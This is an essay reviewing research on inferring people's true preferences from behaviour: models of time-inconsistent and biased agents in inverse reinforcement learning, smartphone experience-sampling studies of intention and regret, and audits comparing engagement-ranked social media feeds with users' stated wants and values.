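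A hyperbolic discount curve isn't irrational in itself. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a standard argument that it suits someone who thinks a reward might vanish at any moment but doesn't know how high the risk is. The longer the reward survives, the lower the risk probably is. But a person who reasoned this way would update their estimate of the risk as they walked, which would raise the value of both options by the same factor, so they would still prefer the café when they reached the door. Switching to the donut therefore suggests a lapse, but only if one decides that the plan deserves more weight than the later choice.

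### Alice, Beth and the donut shop

Two people who discount the future in the same way may act differently if only one of them foresees that their preferences will change. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) distinguishes these two types using a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice is "naive". She plans as though she will keep her present preferences, so she takes the shortest road to the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth is "sophisticated". She has the same preferences as Alice but knows she would give in at the donut shop, so she takes a longer road that avoids it.

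Evans and colleagues wrote a program that considers many possible people at once. Each possible person, θ, is a combination of how much they like each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, whether they discount and foresee it, their *k* and their level of noise. The program then applies Bayes' rule to the observed route:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

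The program found two likely explanations for Alice's route. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and prefers the café to the donut shop, but not strongly enough to walk past the donut shop.

In another test, someone ate donuts on two visits out of three and on the other took Beth's long route to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A version of the model that left out time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

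A made-up calculation shows how the minority choice can win. Suppose a donut lover buys a donut on 90% of visits and, by chance, makes the long detour to the café on 2%. A café lover who struggles with temptation buys a donut half the time and makes the detour on a quarter of visits. The likelihoods of the three visits are

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.016, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.063$$

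If the two types are equally common, the probability that this person prefers the café is 79%. This estimate is high because donut lovers rarely make the detour. If they made it on 10% of visits instead of 2%, the probability would fall to 44%. Evans and colleagues' result also depended on noise, and the probability rose above 0.59 when they assigned very noisy behaviour a lower prior probability. A feed that plays the next video automatically gives people few chances to make a detour, so its log would rarely contain this kind of evidence.

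To see whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the same routes to people. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had previously gone straight to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second, 71 people weren't told this and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs (Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open) or plain preferences (she might have liked the second branch more). The program ranked the explanations in much the same way.

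In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three visits, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This is close to the program's 0.59, but that number is a degree of confidence, not a share of people. With 50 people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café. It does show that many people don't simply count visits. The walker was imaginary, so people's agreement with the program can't show that either is right. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than other people's guesses.

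### Explanations that fit equally well

The program could consider only the kinds of people that its designers had described. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without such restrictions. They split a person into a reward *R*, which covers everything the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An explanation fits if

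$$p(R) = \pi$$

where π is what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn from watching.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward can fit a person's observed behavior if it is paired with the right planner, meaning the process that turns a reward into behavior. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behavior regardless of the reward. If a person watches another video at 21:25, many different pairs of reward and planner predict that choice, and each can be extended to cover the rest of the person's life.

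| What the person wants | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To stop and go to bed | Well, except when something tempting is close |
| To watch the next video | Perfectly |
| Anything but the next video | Perfectly backwards, always choosing the worst option |
| Nothing | Does the same thing whatever the goal |

Acting on the wrong row could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some goal it can't rule out under which its choices lose at least half as much as the worst possible choices would.

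Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanations in the last three rows of the table add only a few instructions to that description, such as "the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 otherwise", so they are almost as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the goals and inverting the planner in the correct explanation also produces another that is about as simple. These results hold for any programming language in which such edits are short.

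Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main evidence is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security number, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include facts like that. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, as does even the same person at different times.

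People constantly guess each other's wishes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires shared "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. A fairly weak one, that people are better than chance at getting what they want, is enough to rule out the person who plans perfectly backwards. Choosing between the first two rows is much harder because both describe ordinary people, though a stronger version of the same assumption would favour the second.

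The theorem also covers survey answers, because answering a question is an action. Someone who takes "I wish I had stopped" as evidence assumes that people tend to report their wishes truthfully. That assumption is sometimes false, but it is more plausible than assuming that people always do what they wish.

### Two gym members

One might hope that the trouble goes away once we know exactly how a person's planning goes wrong. Skalse and Abate show that it doesn't. They imagine someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits that follow +30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1. At the front desk, joining and then exercising is worth

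$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

so it beats going home. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person sees this coming and never joins. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Now suppose we know that a member is naive and that *k* = 1, and we see them join and go home. Someone with quite different rewards would do the same:

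| | Buying a membership | Exercising | Benefits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | −1 | −16 | +30 |
| Second member | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The second member enjoys owning a gym card and gets nothing out of exercise. At the desk, each member values joining at 1 more than going home, and once they have joined, each values exercising at 1 less than going home. Even with noise in their choices, the two would join at the same rate and leave at the same rate. Yet the first has missed out on something worth 13 in total before discounting, while the second has done exactly what suits them.

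Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is general. In nearly every environment that eventually ends, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but would lead an exponential discounter to act differently. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting shrink a reward one step away by the same factor. The result holds even with unlimited data, and for sophisticated and resolute people as well as naive ones. Session lengths are similarly ambiguous, because two different users can produce the same distribution.

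This problem is milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because observing people in new situations can help. If somebody offered the benefits of exercise without the exercise, the first member would accept and the second wouldn't care. An offer of restraint, such as a booking they couldn't cancel, might not tell them apart. Neither would pay for it, since the first expects to turn up anyway and the second doesn't want to. So a refusal to pay for restraint can be a sign of either naivety or contentment. It would be simpler to ask members, when they join, whether they plan to exercise.

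### Choosing what to assume

Evans and colleagues avoided the impossibility result by assuming that people discount hyperbolically, may have false beliefs and otherwise choose with random noise. This works as long as the assumed biases include the one that affected the person's choices. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example where they don't. A graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who attributes everything to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

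Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Their first method assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. They train a neural network on those tasks to learn how the person's goals turn into actions, then use it to infer goals in other tasks. This requires the person to plan the same way in both sets of tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. On a video app, an experimenter could name a clip and watch people look for it. But a short search with a clear end might reveal little about how the same people behave at 21:25 with no clip in mind.

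The second method assumes that the person is close to optimal, instead of requiring known goals. The network starts by imitating a perfect planner, then adjusts its planning and its estimates of the person's goals together.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on twelve kinds of simulated walker in 14-by-14 grids. They scored each method by the reward that perfect planning for its inferred goals would collect, as a percentage of the maximum. The table leaves out the second method, which averaged 86.4%. The last column shows the scores from using an exact planning calculation instead of the neural network and assuming that the walker was close to optimal.

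| Simulated walker | Network assuming perfect choice | Network assuming random noise | Network that learned the bias from known goals | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Naive, no noise | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias helped on average, especially with walkers who were both biased and noisy. But for the naive walkers without noise, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong assumption worked better than a network that had learned the right bias imprecisely. Shah and colleagues concluded that imprecise planning hurt the networks of the time more than flexibility helped them.

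They also ran the second method without the starting assumption that walkers are nearly optimal. The average score fell to 2.6%, much as the impossibility result suggests. Yet this version was the best at predicting what walkers would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 62% for the network that had learned from known goals. A company that chose the model that best predicted behaviour would therefore have picked one that had learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted.

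Chan, Critch and Dragan are more optimistic in *Human irrationality* (2021), because an observer who understands a bias can learn from it. A perfectly rational person who prefers the café goes there every time, whether the preference is slight or strong. Someone who chooses with noise (α = 1) goes 73% of the time if the café is worth 1 more and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals how strong the preference is.

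A lapse can be informative in the same way. In the donut example, suppose we know everything except the café's delayed reward, *c*. If a rational person who doesn't discount walks to the café, we learn only that *c* is more than 2. We learn more if a naive person with *k* = 1 sets out for the café from ten steps before the donut shop, but then goes into the donut shop. Their plan implies that *c* is more than about 4, and their lapse implies that it is less than 32.5. If *k* is really 0.1, however, the same behavior implies that *c* is between about 3.1 and 4.2. The lapse is therefore useful evidence only if we have a good idea of how impatient the person is.

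Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people in small random environments, in a grid and in a driving task. In the random environments, seven of the eight types of irrationality made goals easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias, if the observer had the correct model. In the driving task, short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while other short-sighted drivers merged. Drivers who planned further ahead merged however much they cared about speed, so an observer could learn little about that preference from their driving.

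When the observer assumed that a biased person was only making random errors, the conclusions could be worse than the observer's guesses before seeing any behaviour. An observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one who assumed random errors. For a video app, it would therefore be worth modelling temptation even with a rough estimate of its strength, but only if temptation, rather than habit or a misleading button, keeps people watching.

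### Applying the methods to real people

Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because real people's goals can't be observed directly to check whether the inferred goals are right. An experimenter could ask participants what they want and compare their answers with the inferred goals, but those answers may be biased too.

The largest published application avoids much of this difficulty. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers used a model with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers care about, such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Travel is a favourable case because the destination already reveals most of what the person wants, and few people are tempted to drive much longer than they planned.

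Some recent work builds human limitations into the method and fits it to people's actual choices. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model contains several planners that share one set of goals but look different distances ahead. It estimates how much weight to give each planner based on the situation, such as how close the cars are.

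In episodes that Kim and colleagues had kept out of training, the model correctly predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. On the highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Behavioural cloning, which doesn't try to infer goals, did better than both methods, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% on the highway. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision matched behavioural cloning's accuracy on the highway.

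The result is good evidence that people's foresight is limited and varies with the situation. It is much weaker evidence that the inferred goals are correct, because even Shah and colleagues' worst version predicted behaviour well. Kim and colleagues' inferred rewards correlated with those from the standard method at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, but both methods could be making the same mistake.

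They also looked for links between foresight and personality. Estimated foresight varied less in more anxious pedestrians, but this link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task performance. More impulsive drivers changed their foresight more when a car was close ahead. That link was stronger, but the underlying measure was only weakly reproducible across training runs.

Neither task gave participants much to regret apart from a collision, and both were too short for habits to form. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues' method, like several others that allow for human error, assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. It probably changes on a feed, since past use makes further use more attractive.

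Kim and colleagues propose testing their measure by putting people under time pressure, which should make them look less far ahead. An equivalent test for the inferred goals would need participants who wanted different things, and a way to find out what they wanted without relying on how they crossed the road.

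## Studies that ask people about intention and regret after each session

Researchers can learn what people wanted by asking them while they still remember. In experience sampling, a phone interrupts people during ordinary life with a few short questions about what they are doing or have just done. If the phone also logs their app use, researchers can match each answer to a log entry. This is the most direct way to label individual entries as intended or not.

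*What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (Lukoff, Yu and colleagues, 2018) used the method with 45 American adults. Over two weeks, an app recorded 86,402 occasions on which they used other apps, and showed them questions about 9,318 of those occasions. The questions appeared when an app opened, 15 to 120 seconds later, or just after it closed, and people typically took 11 seconds to answer. The researchers never asked about the same occasion twice, because the first question might change what the person did next. For example, someone who had just answered that they came to read one message might be less likely to stay for the videos.

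### How often people do what they tried not to do

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) gives a rough idea of how common lapses are, because it also covered desires that people did not act on. The researchers gave smartphones to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, and signalled them seven times a day for a week. Participants said whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour, whether it conflicted with their goals, and whether they had tried to resist it or acted on it. They answered 92% of the signals and reported 7,827 desires.

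Just over half of the desires conflicted with no goal. People tried to resist 42% of their desires and acted on about 17% of those, compared with 70% of the ones they didn't resist. A behavioural log would contain only the desires they acted on. For every 1,000 desires, it would contain about 73 that people had tried to resist and 404 that they hadn't, so people would have tried to avoid roughly 15% of the recorded actions.

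The share is probably higher for phones. A second paper on the same data, *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012), found that people failed most often to resist media use, such as social networking and checking email. They gave in to 42% of the media desires they tried to resist, although they tried to resist these less often than other desires. If they tried to resist 30% of media desires (a guess) and acted on 70% of the rest, they would have tried to resist about a fifth of the media use in their logs.

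These figures count only failed resistance, so they miss people who talked themselves into watching a few more videos. Whether resistance worked also depended on circumstances that a log rarely records. People gave in to 26% of the desires they resisted when they were alone, compared with 18% when they had company. Resistance had little effect when they were very drunk.

### Why people open an app, and what they do next

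When Lukoff and colleagues asked people why they were using an app, about 60% of the answers were "to achieve a specific goal" and 40% were "to browse, explore, or pass the time". The researchers called the second kind of use habitual, although people can pass the time deliberately. Participants rated it 0.68 points less meaningful than the first kind on a seven-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for the type of use and the time of day. A low rating doesn't show that people did something they didn't mean to do, since someone may want a silly game because it is undemanding.

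People were also less likely to report a specific goal later in a session than at its start, especially when browsing social media or looking for entertainment. This suggests that people lose track of their purpose, but the sampling may explain part of the difference. The later prompts excluded sessions shorter than 15 seconds, many of which presumably had a specific goal.

The app a person opens is a poor guide to what they intend to do. People on Instagram said they were browsing social media in 46% of samples, communicating in 26% and seeking entertainment in 21%. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, therefore studied individual features. They found that recommendations sidetracked people when placed next to a feature people used on purpose, as Instagram's suggested posts are beside its search function. They also found that short recommended videos kept people watching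 "just a bit more".

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, studied 17 Android users in the United States for a week. When participants opened an app in a sampled session, they answered the question "why are you here", and their phones then took a screenshot every five seconds. In the evening they looked through the screenshots and rated how far they agreed that they regretted each session, from 1 to 7. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps, and its labels matched human ones about 79% of the time.

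When people had opened an app to communicate, nearly 63% of the screenshots showed something else. This slightly overstates how often people strayed from their intention, because it includes notifications, adverts and blank screens. About half of all the screenshots from these sessions showed people browsing, searching or reading comments. The table compares these sessions with ones people began in order to browse.

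| Reason for opening the app | What the screenshots showed | Sessions | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| To communicate | Only communication | 46 | 2.87 |
| To communicate | Other activities as well | 90 | 3.02 |
| To browse social media | Any activity | 181 | 3.95 |

Drifting from messages to the feed added only 0.15 points of regret, while people who set out to browse, and did, regretted it much more. Guo and colleagues suggest that a person who has talked to a friend may be satisfied with the session regardless of what they did afterwards. People can also intend to do something they think is a bad idea. For example, someone who opens TikTok to avoid writing an essay is doing what they intended, and may regret it from the start.

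Only about 2% of the screenshots from sessions that people began in order to browse showed any communication. So in the evening that began with a 25-second message and ended forty minutes later, the message is a fairly good clue that the person came to communicate. It is a much weaker clue that they regretted staying. A company that labelled sessions by their first purpose would train its models on quite different data from a company that labelled them by regret.

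### Time intended and time spent

A more recent study, *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), asked about time instead of purpose. It followed 21 people aged 18 to 33, mostly undergraduates at one university, for seven days. Whenever they left one of twelve monitored apps, a notification might ask them to rate their regret and say whether they had spent less or more time than intended. The phone logged the session's actual length, and a cheap smartwatch recorded heart rate, movement and skin temperature. The analysis covers 1,445 sessions, half of them shorter than 90 seconds.

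Ahmed and colleagues found that regret had a correlation of 0.48 with the gap between intended and actual time, but only 0.20 with duration. The gap accounts for about 23% of the variation in regret, and duration for 4%. In separate regressions that allowed for differences between people, the coefficient was 0.76 for the gap and 0.36 for duration. When both were entered together, duration's coefficient fell to 0.18, while the gap's fell only to 0.72.

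They conclude that people regret losing control of their time more than they regret spending it. Interviews with 16 of the participants support this, though people lost control in different ways. One recalled, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it," which is close to a textbook description of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. Another put the phone down and found that two hours had passed. She hadn't noticed the time, so she wasn't acting against a judgement that she should stop.

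The comparison with duration is less decisive than it looks. Participants reported the gap and the regret in the same short survey after the session, so someone annoyed with themselves could easily have rated both high. Many probably hadn't planned how long to stay and had to supply a length in hindsight. Long sessions may also cause regret by creating the gap, in which case a smaller coefficient for duration in the joint model doesn't mean that they are harmless. Guo and colleagues, who asked about purpose beforehand, found that duration still predicted regret when they held purpose and activity constant. Asking people as they open the app how long they plan to stay, and taking the actual time from the log, would be a better test.

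Reported regret would be hard to interpret even if the question were perfectly timed. Some of it may be guilt, because people constantly hear that scrolling is a waste of time, and a person having a miserable day may regret everything they did that day.

### A pause before the app opens

Behaviour can provide a partial check on these reports. When people try to open another app, the One Sec app makes them wait briefly and lets them cancel. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen tested it in a 2023 field experiment with 280 participants. Ahmed and colleagues report that openings fell by 57% over six weeks.

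People who abandon a visit because of a few seconds' wait probably had no pressing reason for it, as when they open an app out of habit in a lift. But this doesn't show that 57% of openings were unintended, because the wait would also discourage some visits that people would have been mildly glad to make, and participants in such a trial may be unusually keen to cut down. A fall in openings also doesn't show how much less time people spent, because they could open an app less often but stay longer each time.

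The pause creates a new kind of log entry, an attempt to open the app that the person abandoned. A platform could add a pause for a random sample of users and see which openings they abandon most often, for example by time of day or after certain notifications. It could then give similar openings less weight in other users' logs. Allcott and colleagues' trial of daily app limits produced comparable evidence through its delayed "snooze" button, but at the end of a session instead of the beginning.

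### Predicting regret from the log

Surveys and pauses can cover only a small part of a platform's traffic, so their answers would be most useful if a model could learn to predict them from ordinary data. Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret before each session began. They counted a session as regretted if its regret rating was above that person's median, and 34% of sessions met this definition. The label is relative, so a person who hardly minds any of their phone use can still have "regretted" sessions.

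They measured accuracy by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen regretted session higher than a randomly chosen one that was not regretted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The table shows results for people whose other sessions were in the training data and for people who were not in it.

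| Data available before the session | Same people | New person |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use and time | 0.732 | 0.536 |
| Phone use and time, plus smartwatch | 0.740 | 0.555 |

The smartwatch made almost no difference on average. Ahmed and colleagues treated 0.70 as the minimum for a usable model, and only five of the 21 participants reached it with phone data alone. With the smartwatch, five of the 19 participants who had usable recordings reached it, though the two groups of five differed slightly.

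These individual results don't fit the averages in the table. Given the five passing scores, the mean for all 21 people can't be above about 0.72, even if the other 16 just missed the threshold. The 0.732 may instead come from pooling everyone's sessions, which Ahmed and colleagues say gives higher values.

The method of testing probably also makes the model look better than it is. The most useful phone measures were the previous day's screen time and the current day's so far, and the previous day's step count was among the most useful from the watch. The previous day's totals are the same for every session on a given day, so they could identify the day. Because the researchers split sessions at random between training and testing, the model could learn from Tuesday morning's ratings that Tuesday was a bad day, then use that to predict Tuesday afternoon's. Training on the first five days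 and testing on the last two would show how well it predicts ratings on days it hasn't seen. If the model is recognising whole days, it may also be detecting people's moods more than their lapses.

Even taken at face value, these AUCs would mean many mistakes. Suppose that 34 of 100 sessions are regretted, that the model's scores for regretted and other sessions follow bell curves with equal spread, and that a company sets the threshold to catch half of the regretted ones. With an AUC of 0.732, it would flag 17 regretted sessions and about 13 others. With an AUC of 0.536, it would flag 17 regretted sessions and about 30 others, so only 36% of the flags would be right, compared with 34% if it chose sessions at random.

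Unlike an app that tries to warn people in advance, a company cleaning its training data can wait until a session is over, when it knows how long the person stayed and what they looked at. Guo and colleagues found that people most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comments, and least regretted those spent messaging or searching. Among sessions with the same length and stated purpose, those with a larger share of recommended posts or comments still tended to be regretted more, while the choice of app made no clear difference. Platforms already know which posts they recommended, so that share is probably the most useful passive signal. However, these results are averages and don't show how accurately the same features would identify individual regretted sessions.

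Ahmed and colleagues found that regret was slightly higher between midnight and 10 a.m., by 0.30 points on the seven-point scale after allowing for duration, although that period includes scrolling over breakfast as well as in bed. Regret also seemed higher when people came straight from a work app, but the estimated difference of 0.18 points was compatible with no effect.

Even with a larger log, researchers still need to ask users what they intended. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) analysed datasets that included about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. They used predicted clicks and the share of each video watched to estimate how much people valued it. Earlier viewing in a session strengthened the link between viewing time and this estimate, which they interpreted as addiction. But someone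 enjoying the session might also watch more of each video as it went on, and the analysis included no answers from users about whether they had meant to keep watching.

For now, a long late-night session of mostly recommended videos is a reasonable candidate for a lapse, but the evidence is too weak to justify deleting it from the training data. A platform could use these features to decide which sessions to ask users about. It would need answers from many users, because the model of regret worked much better for people whose earlier ratings were available to it, and those people had rated an average of 69 sessions each.

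## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

Feed audits ask people about one post at a time, because someone who regrets an evening on a feed can't easily say which posts the platform should have left out. Researchers collect the posts an engagement-trained feed would show a person, along with posts from a second feed for comparison, and ask the person about each one. If engagement were a good guide to what people want, they should clearly prefer the posts from the first feed.

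Audits often compare a platform's feed with the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. This controls for whom the person follows, since anyone who follows angry people will see angry posts however the platform ranks them. But people might prefer the angriest posts from those accounts and have no way to select them, so researchers have to ask users what they want to see.

### Ten posts from each feed

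Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used this design on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their personalised feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. They then showed each person all the posts in random order and asked about the emotions and politics of each post and whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

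The averages below come from the preprint by Milli and colleagues (2023). They scored the last question as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The last column gives the effect in standard deviations, which measure how much participants' averages for the newest posts differed from one another. This column gives each participant equal weight, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

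| | Newest posts | Engagement feed | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Share of posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wanted, all posts | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Wanted, political posts only | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

Across all posts, people slightly preferred the engagement feed's selection. Among political posts, they preferred the newest ones to those the platform had chosen for them. Political posts from the engagement feed expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations).

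Those political posts still averaged 0.465, well above zero, so people did not reject them overall. If nobody had answered "indifferent", that average would mean people wanted about 73% of them, compared with 76% of the newest political posts.

The chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because accounts that post all day fill it. Reuters and the *New York Times* each appeared more than 500 times in the participants' chronological feeds. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend much more time on the site with the personalised feed, yet that feed did only slightly better on what people said they wanted.

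An outside audit can't show how much of the difference the model learned from users' behaviour. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the engagement feeds and accounted for about 8% of the posts, but he appeared only 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that the company had artificially boosted his posts, which Musk denied. The sample was also unrepresentative, since 77% of participants leaned left.

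### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated and built a third feed from the ten the person most wanted, breaking ties at random. People would be expected to say they wanted more of these posts, since the posts were chosen on that basis, but the new feed also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

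Most of the political improvement came from removing posts by the other side. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the opposing side, so it tended to show people more of what they already agreed with. Reading it did not leave people with significantly different feelings about the two sides than reading the engagement feed did.

This is partly because the pool of posts was small and Twitter's algorithm had selected half of it, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose. A three-point scale produces many ties, and Milli and colleagues also tried breaking them in favour of posts without hostility. The feed then became much less hostile without leaning further towards the reader's own side.

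People may prefer their own political side deliberately. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. If people endorse their political loyalty on reflection, a feed that follows their reflective preferences will also favor their own side.

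Re-ranking posts after the fact can't show how people would respond to the new feed. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested how people respond to recommended news articles. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. Some received the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, others received the one they would ideally most want to read, and a control group received a random one.

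The two models would have recommended different articles to 2,504 people in the first two groups. Of these people, 52% chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read their recommended article, so the ratings below don't depend on who chose to.

| Average rating out of 7 | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyable to read | 4.02 | 3.52 |
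| Reading it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service that made the "ideal" recommendations. But nobody had to pay, and each person read only one article, so the answers about future use are weak evidence of what people would do. The drop in enjoyment matters too, and someone who opens an app to relax could reasonably prefer the "actual" article.

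### Comparing feeds with personal values

A person's values may be a steadier standard than their opinion of a particular post. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts people followed and from their "For You" feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed.

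To compare these results with people's own values, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's place in one ranking and its place in the other. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, security and conformity, and the feed promotes conformity most, followed by caring, nature and security. The differences are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so the squares add up to 12 and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. A mildly negative correlation can therefore arise when a feed promotes the value someone cares about least and otherwise keeps their order.

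On average, people's values correlated positively with the values expressed by the accounts they followed (0.302) but negatively with the values X amplified (−0.150). X tended to promote posts about conformity to rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. The estimates pool many people's feeds, so they are better evidence about X's general tendencies than about how it treats any one user.

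The average also combines different results for Democrats and Republicans. The correlation with amplified values was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a second study, it was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans. The evidence of misalignment is fairly consistent for Democrats but not for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.070 among Democrats and 0.056 among Republicans. X weights replies far more heavily than likes, so Democrats who reply to posts they object to may see more such posts and reply again.

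This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. Only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, had labelled values, and about 65 of those interactions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say a larger study needs to test whether replies cause the misalignment.

A feed can also use people's stated values directly. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users a slider for each of the 19 values and re-ranked their feeds to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could produce feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. People recognised a feed ranked by their settings 72.6% of the time when they had set one value and 61.5% of the time when they had set several.

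### Building a feed and correcting one

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), American social media users aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

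The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had it, 20 in the final sample. They also defined the gap broadly. A person counted if they engaged with a low-quality post and gave that type of content no more than one coin, although an even split would give each post only 1.25 coins.

In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional young people, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person. The researchers compared these feeds with one ranked by the posts' total engagement. Participants' feeds put trustworthy sources nearer the top, and resembled the engagement ranking even less than random feeds did. The mix of political views in participants' feeds was similar to that in the engagement feed, whereas Milli and colleagues' re-ranking produced one-sided feeds.

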